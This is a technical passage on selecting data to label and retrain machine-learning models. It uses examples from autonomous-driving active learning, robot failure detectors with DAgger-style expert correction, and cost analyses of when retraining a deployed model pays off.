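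That test probably favours the experts in turn. They often picked many frames from the same video, so some of their test images may closely resemble their training images. Even so, active learning matched or beat the experts on people and bicycles. Labelling times for the two methods were within 5% of each other, and active learning saved the experts the work of searching. The size of its advantage on ordinary night driving is unclear, because neither test used a random sample of night frames. The comparison also had no randomly chosen training set, so it can't show how much of the improvement came simply from adding 19,000 night images.

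The new detectors performed about the same as the old one on the original test set, so an operator who relied on that set would have concluded that the new data had no effect.

### Failures removed per label

Rules based on uncertainty and distance don't measure how much a label will help. Suppose a fleet has saved three groups of images, and a score combining uncertainty and distance ranks dirty-lens images first, new billboards second and night cyclists last. Suppose also that cleaning the lens would fix the dirty-lens failures without any labels, and that training on all the night cyclists would prevent 200 of the 300 failures in a similar future batch.

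| Group | Images | Average score | Wrong now | Failures that labels would prevent | Failures prevented per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty lens | 3,000 | 0.9 | 2,100 (70%) | 0 once someone cleans the lens | 0 |
| New billboards | 6,000 | 0.8 | 60 (1%) | At most 60 | At most 0.01 |
| Night cyclists | 600 | 0.6 | 300 (50%) | 200 | 0.33 |

If an operator who can label 3,000 cases ranked the groups by score or by number of failures, they would mistakenly use every label on dirty lenses. Night cyclists rank first by failures prevented per label, with at least 33 times the value for billboards. The operator could label all 600 night cyclist cases, remind the fleet to clean its cameras, and leave the other 2,400 labels unused.

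The error rates in the table are unknown at the start, but labelling 50 random images from each group would give rough estimates. The estimate would be about 50% for the night cyclists, give or take 14 percentage points, and near zero for the billboards, which is enough to rank them. Someone still has to look at the images to see why the answers are wrong, because the cause, such as dirt or darkness, can't be identified from a score. The operator may also want to weight the error rates by harm. If the car brakes sharply for a person printed on a billboard, the billboards could deserve a higher rank even with an error rate of 1%.

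Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a procedure called MOSAIC in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*. They tested it on public driving datasets, with a network that plans a car's path from sensor data.

1. Divide the pool into groups, such as clips from different cities, and rank the clips in each group by how well the current model drives on them.
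2. For each group, train on a few small batches and fit a curve for the improvement from n added clips, a(1 − e^(−n/τ)). Here a is the most the group can contribute and τ determines how quickly the benefit runs out.
3. Add one clip at a time from whichever group promises the largest further improvement.

The curve shows diminishing returns. If a is 200 prevented failures and τ is 150 labels for the night cyclists, the first 150 labels prevent 126 failures and the next 150 prevent only 47. All 600 together prevent 196, close to the 200 assumed above. An operator could stop after 300 and use the other 300 labels on other cases.

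The researchers started with a planner trained on 1,000 ten-second clips and added more from a pool of 31,539. Before they added any, the planner scored 72.0 on a combination of nine measures, including avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

| Selection rule | 250 clips added | 1,000 added | 4,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest entropy | 70.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 |
| Random | 72.8 | 75.8 | 80.4 |
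| Core-set | 76.3 | 80.5 | 83.6 |
| MOSAIC | 77.4 | 81.7 | 84.3 |

Choosing clips by entropy was worse than choosing them at random at every budget, and adding up to 1,000 of these clips lowered the planner's score. This may be because several paths are often acceptable at a junction, so high entropy may reflect a real choice of routes instead of a gap in what the model has learned. Core-set selection needed a quarter as many clips to match the score that random choice reached with 4,000, and MOSAIC needed 18% as many.

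The best source of clips changed as the budget grew, which a fixed ranking of groups would not have reflected. Boston and Singapore gave the largest early gains, and MOSAIC initially selected clips mainly from them. It then moved to Pittsburgh, where the benefit lasted longer, and used every clip from that city before the budget reached 4,000. Las Vegas contributed little.

MOSAIC's lead over core-set selection is only about one point. It also appears to fit its curves on the same validation data used for the final scores, which would give it a small advantage. Ranking clips by driving score requires recordings for which the correct behaviour is known. Without that ranking, the method still beat random choice by a wide margin, so an operator with unlabelled data could use the groups and curves alone. The curves treat each group's benefit as independent of the others, which is wrong if, for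 example, clips of night cyclists in one city help the model detect those in another.

On a second pool of already difficult scenes, the rules ranked in the same order but scored closer together. With 1,600 clips added, entropy scored 87.8, random choice 88.6, core-set 89.3 and MOSAIC 90.2. Careful selection helps more when most of the pool is routine, as fleet data usually is.

### Groups that the model cannot learn

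The dirty-lens images are a simple case of a wider problem, where a model stays uncertain about some inputs however many labels it receives. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, found this problem in visual question answering, where a model answers a written question about a picture. They tested eight selection rules on four datasets with five models. The rules mostly did no better than random selection, and sometimes did worse.

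To find out why, they trained a model on a fully labelled pool and recorded the probability it assigned to the correct answer on each pass through the data. For 25% to 30% of the examples in the main dataset, this probability stayed low throughout. Labelling errors were too rare to explain so many. The researchers looked at 100 such examples from each of two datasets, and all of them fell into recognisable groups. Some questions required the model to read text in the picture or to know facts from outside it. Others had several correct answers, such as a question about what is on a crowded shelf. Still others needed more reasoning steps than the model could manage.

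Karamcheti and colleagues call these groups collective outliers. Uncertainty rules pick them because the model's confidence is low, and disagreement rules pick them because its answers vary. Diversity rules also pick them because their features differ from those of the examples already chosen, so combining uncertainty with diversity doesn't solve the problem.

Removing half of the pool, mostly outliers, made the selection rules two to three times as efficient as random choice. Removing a quarter or a tenth helped less. This is good evidence that the outliers caused the failure, but an operator can't copy the method, because identifying the outliers required labels for the whole pool.

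A small trial can partly show whether labelling more cases from a group would help. The operator labels perhaps a hundred cases from the group, trains the model on half of them, and checks whether errors fall on the other half. If they don't, more labels of the same kind are unlikely to help. The images may still be worth storing, because a later model with a different design might learn from them. For example, it might be able to use labelled shop signs that the current network can't read.

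### When the whole group is new

Uncertainty can also be a poor guide among cases the model could learn. In *When Active Learning Fails*, Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict properties of materials, leaving out every compound that contained a particular element. Fluorine compounds were strongly out-of-distribution for models trained without them. The average error in predicted formation energy (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements) was 0.04 electronvolts per atom on familiar compounds and 1.09 on those with fluorine. Iron compounds were barely out-of-distribution for models trained without iron, with the error rising only from 0.04 to 0.06.

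They set aside a fifth of the omitted compounds for testing and added the rest to the training set in stages, choosing either the most uncertain compounds or a random selection. They measured uncertainty by the spread in predictions among five networks trained from different random starts, or among 500 variations of one trained network.

For fluorine, choosing compounds at random worked at least as well as choosing them by uncertainty until a fifth of the available compounds were in the training set. When uncertainty was measured with variations of a single network, this held until about half of the compounds were in the set. For iron, the five-network measure was slightly better than random choice throughout, but the difference was within the variation between runs. When the models predicted band gap instead, no uncertainty measure beat random choice for fluorine. Two types of model based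 on decision trees gave similar results for formation energy, so the problem is not limited to neural networks.

Dale and colleagues also tried calibrating the uncertainties to match the errors on familiar compounds, but this generally didn't reduce the amount of new data the models needed. One method rescales every uncertainty in the same way, which leaves the ranking unchanged and so can hardly affect the selection. The other uses a small neural network that can change the ranking. In the fluorine test, it almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar compounds, but its correction didn't reliably carry over to unfamiliar ones.

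A model that has never trained on fluorine can probably learn something from almost any fluorine compound, which would explain why random choice worked so well. Every candidate in the pool already contained fluorine, so the study didn't test whether warning signals help detect that fluorine is new. The results suggest that an operator can use OOD scores or simple metadata to find an unfamiliar group, as NVIDIA did when it narrowed its search to night images, then choose cases within the group at random or for diversity. Once the model has learned the basics, its uncertainty may become a better guide to which cases to label.

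### Why some labels should go to random cases

Every rule so far selects from cases that a signal has flagged, so failures that trigger no signal never reach an annotator. The classifier that recognised only 5% of unfamiliar big cats, for example, was confident about most of them. To find such failures, the operator has to label a random sample of cases, including ones the model was confident about.

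Suppose a system handles 100,000 images a week and flags 4,000. The operator can label 1,000 images, and picks 800 at random from the flagged images and 200 at random from the unflagged ones.

| | Images | Labelled | Found wrong | Estimated failures in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,000 | 800 | 320 (40%) | 1,600 |
| Not flagged | 96,000 | 200 | 10 (5%) | 4,800 |

The flagged images are eight times as likely to be wrong, so the trigger is useful, but it catches only about 1,600 of 6,400 failures, or 25%. This figure is rough because it rests on just ten errors found among the unflagged images, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 38%. Even at 38%, the trigger would miss most failures. Labelling another 200 flagged images instead would have revealed nothing about these missed failures.

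Flagged images over-represent failures, so the operator has to weight the labels to estimate the overall failure rate. Each labelled image from the flagged group represents 5 images, and each one from the unflagged group represents 480. With these weights, the estimate is 320 × 5 + 10 × 480 = 6,400 failures in 100,000 images, or 6.4%, although the model got 33% of the labelled images wrong. The weights depend on how likely each image was to be chosen, so the software needs to record that probability. This is easy for random choice within a group but hard for a rule like core-set, where each choice depends on the ones before it.

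A random sample also provides a fair test set, which NVIDIA's comparison lacked. The operator can keep part of each week's sample out of training and test the old and new models on the same cases, which neither model was used to select. The sample has to come from current data, since NVIDIA's original test set did not show the improvement at night.

Random cases are less useful for training than well-chosen ones. In the NVIDIA tests with batches of 200,000 images, accuracy was 68.0 when the software added the images with the lowest uncertainty, 73.4 when it added random images and 75.3 when it added those with the highest uncertainty. Reserving a share for random cases therefore gives up some training value for the sake of measurement, though it also protects against selection rules that fail as badly as entropy did for the driving planner. *Physical AI* similarly recommends balancing the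 information gained from each case against how well the collection represents real conditions.

The right size for this share depends on how precise an estimate the operator needs. With 200 labels, an estimated failure rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and halving that margin takes 800 labels. If the model is wrong on only 0.1% of unflagged inputs, there is an 82% chance that 200 labels will include no failures, so the operator would have to combine samples over many weeks.

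The server can sample ordinary frames only if the car uploads them, and it won't if its triggers respond only to hard braking or high scores. A simple solution is to add a trigger that fires at random times, whatever the model's confidence, and reserve a small part of the upload limit for it. Even then, the sample covers only cars whose owners have agreed to share data, and those owners may drive in different places from the rest of the fleet.

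## Robots that ask for help and learn from the correction

After a robot arm knocks over a cup, someone has to show it how to carry on from there. Labeling the saved images weeks later, as annotators can with street images from cars, is not enough. Robots that handle objects often learn by imitation. A person steers the arm through a task a few dozen times, and engineers train a policy, the model that turns camera images and joint positions into movements, to copy what the person did at each moment.

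These demonstrations contain only the states that a skilled person gets into. If the policy slips on 0.5% of its steps, it has a 63% chance of slipping at least once in a 200-step task. A slip might leave the gripper two centimetres to the left of anywhere it went in the demonstrations. The policy has no example of how to get back, so its next movement is also more likely to be wrong and may take the arm further off course. *DISEIL* (Khanal, A V and Rana, 2026) describes this accumulation of mistakes as covariate shift. The policy causes this shift itself, whereas an image classifier's error has no effect on the next image. More demonstrations of the same kind add little, because a skilled person rarely ends up two centimetres off.

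### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published the standard remedy in 2011. They called it DAgger, short for dataset aggregation.

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy, let it make its own mistakes, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in those states.
4. Add these states and actions to the original demonstrations.
5. Retrain the policy on everything collected so far, and repeat from step 2.

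After a few rounds, the training set also includes the states that the policy's mistakes lead to, with examples of how to recover from them. The drawback is that the expert spends much of their time on states the policy already handles well. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how later versions reduce this. In human-gated DAgger, a supervisor takes control only when the robot needs correcting, but has to watch it constantly. In robot-gated DAgger, the robot monitors a warning signal during each attempt and calls the expert when the signal crosses a threshold. The expert then takes over, and the recording from that moment on becomes training data.

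The early robot-gated methods differ mainly in the signal that triggers a request for help. SafeDAgger trains a classifier to predict when the policy is about to depart from the expert's actions. EnsembleDAgger measures disagreement among several policies, and ThriftyDAgger combines novelty with an estimate of risk to target a set rate of requests. Diff-DAgger is for diffusion policies, which produce movements by gradually removing noise, and uses the policy's training loss as the signal.

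### Four newer detectors

More recent work treats failure detection as a task of its own, and the detectors differ in what an operator has to collect first.

| Detector | Warning signal | What it needs | Alarm when |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | Unfamiliar observations, in its best version | Successful runs only | The score passes a threshold that changes during the run |
| FIPER | Unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions | 10 to 50 successful runs | Both scores are high |
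| SAFE | A failure score learned from the policy's features | Labelled successes and failures | The score passes a threshold that changes during the run |
| VLA-FAIL | Feature distance and inconsistent plans | The policy's training data, and runs for setting thresholds | Either score is high |

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reasoned that because demonstrations are successes, a failing run should look unfamiliar, and they built FAIL-Detect on this idea. Their best-performing failure score uses a network that learns to convert observations from successful runs into standard random noise. The network converts an unfamiliar observation into noise of improbable size. Computing the score took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 for STAC, an earlier method that samples 256 plans and checks whether successive ones agree.

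Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged, so guessing gives 50%. FAIL-Detect averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Both figures use whichever of several scores did best in each test, a choice an operator could not make in advance. The detector also performed poorly when a real robot started in unfamiliar conditions, such as a crumpled towel with a spatula beside it. With thresholds set from ordinary runs, most scores raised many false alarms and at times flagged nearly every successful run. Thresholds set from successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but someone has to collect those runs for every new setting.

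*SAFE* uses failures as well. It is for vision-language-action models (VLAs), policies that follow written instructions across many tasks. These policies routinely face unfamiliar tasks, so unfamiliarity alone is a poor sign of trouble. When a VLA fails, its internal features tend to move into the same region whatever the task, and a small network can learn to recognise that region. For the real-robot tests, the researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, a total of 780 labelled runs.

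The detector's average AUROC was 0.78 on simulated tasks it had not trained on. A nearest-neighbour distance that used the same labelled runs scored 0.74, and scores based on the policy's output probabilities ranged from 0.54 to 0.62 on the models that provide them. The version of the detector that scored 0.78 sums its outputs over the run, so the run-length flaw described earlier could have inflated its score, but a second version without this summing scored 0.77.

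### Why FIPER waits for two signs

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* describes a detector, FIPER, that adds up the unfamiliarity of observations over a sliding window of recent steps. A policy can often cope with a strange observation, especially a brief one, but several in a row are more dangerous because errors in the actions can build up until the policy cannot recover. When the detector judged each step separately in a test, it flagged most of the successful runs.

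Even a long unfamiliar stretch may be harmless if the policy can still handle it, so FIPER also samples a batch of possible movements and measures their uncertainty. It uses entropy instead of variance because a task often has several good solutions. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and its sideways movement runs from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right), divided into eight equal bins. If half of the sampled movements go far left and half far right, the variance is 1 and the entropy is 0.69 nats. If they spread evenly over the whole range, including straight into the obstacle, the entropy rises to 2.08 nats but the variance falls to 0.33, so variance would wrongly rank the first case as more uncertain.

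On three simulated and two real tasks, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 78%, compared with 67% for the unfamiliarity score alone and 74% for the action score alone. FIPER's accuracy ranged from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing a chair. Because it waits for both signs, its alarms came later, on average 30% of the way through the time allowed for the task, compared with 18% for the unfamiliarity score alone.

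The 91% detection rate mentioned earlier was for this setting, which also raised an alarm on 35% of successful runs. A stricter threshold, with a proven limit on false alarms under familiar conditions, reduced that to 16%, but detection fell to 72% and the average alarm came almost halfway through a run.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite choice and raises an alarm on either of two signals. The first is the Mahalanobis distance of the policy's last-layer features from its training data. The second is the mismatch between consecutive plans. A VLA typically plans a series of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again, so the unused end of the old plan overlaps with the start of the new one. These overlapping parts tend to disagree when the policy is struggling. The score divides the mismatch by the robot's speed, since the same mismatch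 matters more during slow, precise work.

They accept either signal because some failures show only one. For example, a robot that keeps repeating the same failed grasp may have consistent plans but unusual features. On six real tasks with two VLAs, however, the plan check alone had an average PR-AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.86 for the pair. Adding the feature distance raised the PR-AUC from 0.83 to 0.91 on a drawer task with one VLA, but lowered it from 0.99 to 0.74 on a kitchen task with the other. When either signal can trigger an alarm, adding a weak one also adds its false alarms. The pair does tend to warn earlier, and it slowed the policies by only 1% to 2%. Neither signal is likely to catch a robot that confidently stops halfway or carries out the wrong instruction.

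### Unnecessary calls

When a robot calls an expert it doesn't need, the expert records a demonstration of something the policy could already do. This problem gets worse as the robot improves. The table applies FIPER's rates at the more sensitive setting to 100 runs, assuming those rates stay the same as the policy gets better.

| Robot's success rate | Failures caught | Unnecessary calls | Share of calls that were needed |
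|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46 | 18 | 72% |
| 80% | 18 | 28 | 39% |
| 95% | 5 | 33 | 12% |

A threshold that works in the first round of DAgger may therefore be far too sensitive by the fifth. As with the earlier monitors, the detector has to be refitted whenever the model is retrained.

Unnecessary calls do more harm when several robots share one expert. In *ARMADA*, Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) built such a system. Calls join a queue, and the next free operator takes the oldest one. A false alarm from one robot can delay help for another that is about to drop something. The OpenVLA monitor described earlier raised more than three alarms per ordinary run, so it would quickly fill the queue.

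ARMADA's detector compares the run so far with every demonstration, matches their moments to minimize the total difference, and uses the difference from the closest demonstration as its score. Yu and colleagues report an average balanced accuracy of nearly 95% across four real-world tasks: pouring marbles, hanging up a mug, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. In another comparison in the paper, the detector scored 94.5% on the marbles but only 80.2% on the mug. Even with perfect scores on the other two tasks, the four-task average would be 93.7%, so accuracy probably varied between sets of runs. The detector gave a false alarm when the robot took unusually long to grasp the mug but eventually succeeded.

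### Calls that come too late

After some failures, the expert has nothing useful to demonstrate. For example, nobody can finish pouring marbles into a bowl once they have scattered across the table. ARMADA therefore rewinds the arm after an alarm, returning it to its position at the last moment when the score was at most a fifth of its current value. A person still has to put the objects back before the expert can demonstrate from there, but rewinding makes a late alarm less damaging.

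The researchers began with 50 demonstrations per task, then ran three rounds of trials, retraining after the first and second. The success rate rose by 25.9% on average, more than four times the gain from Sirius, a method that needs a person watching throughout. The paper's abstract describes this as a fourfold increase in the success rate itself, which is a different claim. The share of human control fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, although ARMADA needed more help in the first round because of the rewinding. Without rewinding, the gains in success were noticeably smaller. Some failures remained after retraining because the policy could not detect how far the mug had turned, and more corrections of its movements are unlikely to fix that.

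Asking for help too early can also waste the expert's effort. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, the policy reliably manages the first 80 and then fails at a grasp, and the expert has time for 2,400 actions. If the expert takes over at the start, they can give 12 demonstrations, each with 80 steps that the robot didn't need. If they take over at step 80, they can demonstrate the grasp 20 times. If they take over at step 120, after the gripper has missed, they can give 30 demonstrations, but these may show only how to recover from a miss, not how to avoid one.

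Zhao and colleagues tested this on a simulated drawer task, with six fixed takeover times and the same number of expert actions for each. The retrained policy succeeded in 42% of runs when the expert had taken over immediately, and in 78% when the expert had waited until step 80.

TimelyDAgger tries to learn from the expert's behaviour when to call for help. It monitors the features that pass from the part of a VLA that interprets images and language to the part that generates movements, and calls the expert when they depart too far from the pattern in the demonstrations. It then uses the expert's first few actions to adjust the threshold for the next run. If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the call probably came too late, and the threshold goes down. If the expert does what the policy would have done anyway, the call was probably too early, and the threshold goes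 up. Runs without a call leave the threshold unchanged, so one that is much too high could stay there while the robot fails without ever calling the expert. ARMADA's calibration avoids this by also adjusting after failures that the detector missed.

Zhao and colleagues compared four ways of collecting the same number of expert actions, in 15 combinations of simulated task and VLA. TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate in 13 of them and averaged 70%. Diff-DAgger averaged 52%, and complete demonstrations from the start averaged 49%. A rule that handed over only after a failure, used as a stand-in for a human supervisor, averaged 47%, slightly worse than complete demonstrations, which use no warning signal.

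A detector can accurately predict which runs will fail but still request help at moments that don't produce useful training data. On a task with unfamiliar objects, Diff-DAgger's signal had a PR-AUC of 0.98, but the policy trained on the resulting demonstrations succeeded in 42% of runs, compared with 48% for a policy trained on complete demonstrations.

The expert in these simulations was a program that the researchers assumed could finish the task from any takeover point, but a person would find some of those points harder. TimelyDAgger also did best in tests on a real robot that plugged in a cable with the socket board in two new positions. Those results come from selected sequences of 30 consecutive trials, so they are weaker evidence than a complete record would be.

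### Which failure to correct

A signal computed from one run at a time can't show whether a failure repeats an earlier one. With a small budget for corrections, the expert may correct one common mistake repeatedly and never reach the others. DISEIL, the method of Khanal and colleagues, analyzes a whole round of failures before requesting the expert's help.

1. Run the policy from many starting positions, and mark each failed run where the policy's loss first stays high for several steps.
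2. Describe that moment with six numbers, such as the object's position, its rotation and its distance from the gripper.
3. Group similar failures, and pick a large and serious group that has not just received a correction.
4. Have a language model propose a starting position for the demonstration, and check that the robot can reach it.
5. Record one expert demonstration from there, retrain the policy, and repeat.

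They tested DISEIL on five simulated tasks, once with camera images as input and once with exact positions, for ten settings in total. The policies started with 4 to 20 demonstrations and succeeded 43% to 67% of the time. After 20 more demonstrations, DISEIL succeeded 88.6% to 100% of the time and was the best or joint best method in every setting. Its average lead over the strongest alternative was 2.8 percentage points. In three settings where they varied the number of demonstrations, the lead was 9.1 points with 10 demonstrations and 2.8 with 40, so choosing carefully mattered most when demonstrations were scarce.

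In the same three settings, they also ran a control in which the expert corrected a randomly chosen failure each round.

| What the expert corrects | Grid navigation, images | Pushing a T-shaped block, positions | Opening a door, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (starting policy) | 47.0% | 46.2% | 43.1% |
| A random failure | 89.1% | 82.3% | 80.0% |
| The failure with the highest loss | 89.1% | 92.0% | 81.8% |
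| Best existing method's choice | 89.1% | 94.1% | 84.2% |
| DISEIL's choice | 91.3% | 96.1% | 88.6% |

Correcting random failures produced 95% of DISEIL's improvement on the grid, 72% on the block and 81% on the door. So most of the benefit came from having an expert correct the robot's own failures, whichever ones were chosen. Choosing which failures to correct still mattered on the block and the door, where random correction also did worse than the best existing method.

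Always picking the failure with the highest loss did worse than DISEIL, even though the individual demonstrations were about equally surprising to the policy. This is probably because the most difficult cases tend to resemble each other, which also made uncertainty a poor guide when selecting from stored data.

DISEIL's budget counts demonstrations regardless of length. Its demonstrations start earlier in the task than those of the other methods, so the expert may have to control the robot for longer. A person acted as the expert only on the grid. The grouping also relies on exact object positions from the simulator, which a real robot would have to estimate from its cameras.

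### Collecting data for types of failure

Engineers can also group failures from ordinary operating logs and then collect data for each group. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) did this in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* for a wheeled robot driving through simulated offices. The robot's policy takes a camera image, the robot's speed and a goal position, and outputs acceleration commands. From each run that ended in a collision, they kept the frames near the collision that differed noticeably from neighbouring frames. A vision-language model wrote an explanation of each collision. A language model then sorted the explanations into types several times, using differently worded prompts, and merged the results into one list.

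The list included thin protruding objects, blank walls and gaps that the robot had misjudged. Several entries, such as glass doors, matched failure types that earlier researchers had found by hand. Gupta and colleagues then collected demonstrations in parts of the building with these features and fine-tuned the policy with 40,000 additional samples. For comparison, they fine-tuned it with the same number of samples collected uniformly.

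| Policy | Runs that failed |
|---|---|
| Original | 46% |
| 40,000 extra samples, collected uniformly | 34% |
| 40,000 extra samples, aimed at the failure types | 18% |

The targeted data cut the failure rate by 28 percentage points, and the uniform data cut it by 12. Because both policies received the same amount of new data, the experiment comes close to a direct test of using failures to guide data collection. The comparison was run only once and has no error bars, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a 16-point gap if the number of test runs was reasonable.

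Gupta and colleagues also used a language model to monitor the robot's camera images for danger. Adding the same list of failure types to the model's instructions raised its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of failures caught, from 67% to 77%. In a different building the score rose from 41% to 50%, so the monitor remained unreliable there.

The explanations behind such a list can be wrong. On a set of kitchen-robot failures with known causes, another language model judged that the model's explanation matched the expert's in 76% of simulated cases and 57% of real ones. A few wrong explanations may not matter if the common types still emerge, but an engineer should watch some of the recordings before sending anyone to collect 40,000 samples. The experiment also doesn't show how much grouping the failures into types helped. Testing this would take a third policy, fine-tuned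 on samples from around the recorded collision sites without any grouping.

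## Deciding whether to retrain and checking that it helped

An operator with a confirmed alarm and labelled failures has most of what they need to retrain the model, but retraining can still be the wrong response, as with the dirty lenses in the earlier example.

In a hypothetical parcel-sorting centre, a model uses a photograph of each parcel to assign it to a handling class, such as "fragile" or "oversized". The centre handles 20,000 parcels a week, and each wrong answer costs €4 to correct. The model's error rate is normally 2%, but a random labelled sample now gives an estimate of 5%.

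### Finding the cause

| Cause | What the signals show | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Broken camera or data pipeline | OOD scores jump suddenly, often on one camera or after a software release | Repair it, and keep the bad images out of the training set |
| Changed inputs, same rule | OOD scores rise; confidence may or may not fall | Nothing if errors have not risen; otherwise recalibrate, reweight or fine-tune |
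| Changed class frequencies | The shares of predicted classes move, while single parcels look familiar | Adjust the output probabilities |
| New class | OOD scores may rise for a group of similar parcels; annotators find no label that fits | Send these parcels to a person, then add the class |
| Changed rule | Often nothing; only fresh labels reveal it | Correct the old labels and retrain fully, or withdraw the model |

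The pipeline is the easiest thing to check. An engineer can plot the raw inputs by camera and software version and look for a jump on the date the alarm began. Some pipeline faults are hard to spot, such as Hodge and colleagues' example of a software module that works in Celsius inside a system that uses Fahrenheit. A reading of 20 is plausible on either scale, so a check for impossible values would miss the error. If the trouble began with the last model update, the quickest fix is to restore the previous model.

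When the inputs have changed but the rule has not, recalibration is enough if the model still gives the right answers but with the wrong confidence. If it gives more wrong answers, the old training data may still help. Reweighting multiplies each training example's influence by the frequency of that kind of input in the live data divided by its frequency in the training data. If padded envelopes make up 2% of the training photographs and 20% of live ones, each padded envelope in the training set counts ten times as much. Podkopaev and Ramdas warn that the guarantees for this method typically become meaningless when the training data don't cover the live inputs. If the training set has no padded envelopes, there is nothing to reweight, and the operator has to buy labels and fine-tune the model.

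A change in class frequencies may need no training at all. If π is a class's share of the data, the corrected probability is

p′(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · π_live(y) / π_train(y)

Suppose there are only two classes, and half the training parcels were fragile but now only one in five is. If the model gives a parcel a 0.70 probability of being fragile, the correction lowers it to 0.37, so the parcel is now classified as not fragile. The correction works only if fragile parcels look the way they did before. Podkopaev and Ramdas doubt that assumption in medicine, where an epidemic makes a disease more common while mutations may change its symptoms. They also show that a large change in frequencies can be harmless. In their example, one class falls from 70% to 30% of the data, but the classes are so far apart that the original model still separates them.

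A changed rule is the hardest cause to notice, because the scores stay the same. If the centre decides that wine bottles no longer count as fragile, adding new labels to the old training set would teach the model conflicting answers for the same kind of parcel, so someone has to correct or drop the old labels for wine bottles. If errors could injure someone and the new labels will take weeks, the operator should withdraw the model in the meantime.

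### Whether retraining pays

Suppose the annotators find that a large retailer has switched to paper packaging. The team expects retraining to lower the error rate from 5% to only 3%, because some of the new parcels are hard even for people to classify.

| Cost of retraining | € |
|---|---|
| 3,000 labels at €1 each | 3,000 |
| Computing | 500 |
| Engineers' time for training and testing | 6,000 |
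| Gradual rollout | 1,500 |
| Possible new errors: a 10% chance of a fault costing €8,000 | 800 |
| Total | 11,800 |

The last cost assumes a fault that adds 5 percentage points to the error rate for two weeks before anyone notices.

Retraining would prevent 400 errors a week, worth €1,600, so it would pay for itself after 7.4 weeks in service. This estimate counts only 2 points of the 3-point rise in errors because the new model won't reverse all of it. Counting the whole rise would shorten break-even to 4.9 weeks. If the model gains only 1 point, break-even will take almost 15 weeks.

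Whether to retrain also depends on how long the change will last. If the paper packaging is a Christmas design that disappears in five weeks, retraining saves at most €8,000, which is less than it costs. OOD scores don't measure this duration, so somebody has to ask the retailer.

Retraining is much easier to justify when an error can injure someone. But retraining may also introduce new errors that injure someone, which is a reason to test the retrained model more thoroughly.

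### Schedule, alarm or forecast

Many teams retrain at fixed intervals. This is easy to plan, but it spends money when nothing has changed and can leave a sudden failure uncorrected for weeks. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021), a paper about Amazon's own monitoring product, compared fixed intervals with retraining triggered by observed error in a simulation with a drifting model. The error-triggered policy gave a clearly better trade-off between error and the number of retrainings, but it requires labels to arrive soon enough to measure the error.

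A shift detector that uses only inputs can trigger retraining without waiting for labels, but retraining at every alarm ignores the cost of retraining. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) proposed CARA, an algorithm that weighs this cost against the cost of keeping a stale model. On synthetic data, CARA did about as well as an optimal rule applied with hindsight.

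Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, define the quantity to minimise over a planning period as

total cost = α · (number of retrainings) + sum of the error rates in each period

α = c / (eN)

Here c is the cost of one retraining, e is the cost of one error, and N is the number of predictions per period. For the parcels, α is 11,800 / (4 × 20,000), or about 0.15, so one retraining costs as much as getting about 15% of a week's parcels wrong.

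Their method, UPF, forecasts this cost:

1. Collect the models and labelled data from earlier periods, and measure each model's error rate on its own and later periods.
2. Fit a simple regression that predicts the error rate from the date of training, the date of use, the gap between them and statistics on how far the data have shifted.
3. Forecast the range of possible total costs with and without retraining now.
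4. Retrain if the 95th percentile of the cost is lower with retraining.

A shift score is therefore one input to the forecast and doesn't trigger retraining by itself. The table shows results for predicting whether electricity prices in New South Wales will rise or fall. ADWIN is a shift detector, used here with a 5% significance level.

| Policy | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost |
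|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best schedule in hindsight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |
| UPF | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| ADWIN alarm | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| CARA | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0 | 2.78 |
| Fixed interval, chosen by CARA | 1.0 | 2.54 | 1.0 | 3.34 |

The alarm triggered the same number of retrainings at both retraining costs, which was too few at the low cost and too many at the high cost. UPF retrained more often at the low cost than at the high one, but still less than half as often as the best schedule for the low cost.

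Small differences in this table mean little. At the higher price, neither CARA nor the best schedule ever retrained, so their costs should be identical, but they differ by 0.10, probably because the rows come from different sets of runs. UPF's lead of 0.58 over the alarm at that price is too large to explain this way.

UPF had the lowest average cost over a range of prices on six of seven datasets, and CARA did slightly better on the seventh, flight delays. UPF's lead was under 0.5% on two datasets of online reviews. On wildlife photographs, its cost was 18% below that of the next best policy, an ADWIN alarm, but this result is based on three trials.

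Regol and colleagues also prove a limit on how many retrainings the best schedule can include:

r ≤ T − √(α / L)

T is the number of periods, and L is the most that training one period later can change the error rate on any period's data. The limit can be higher than the number of retrainings that would save money. Suppose the parcel model ages slowly, with L at 0.2 percentage points a week, and the team plans 12 weeks ahead. The limit is then three retrainings. But a model retrained in week 6 could be at most 1.2 points better for the seven weeks that remain, which would save at most €6,720, and retraining costs €11,800. Retraining in any other week would not save more, so even one retraining would lose money.

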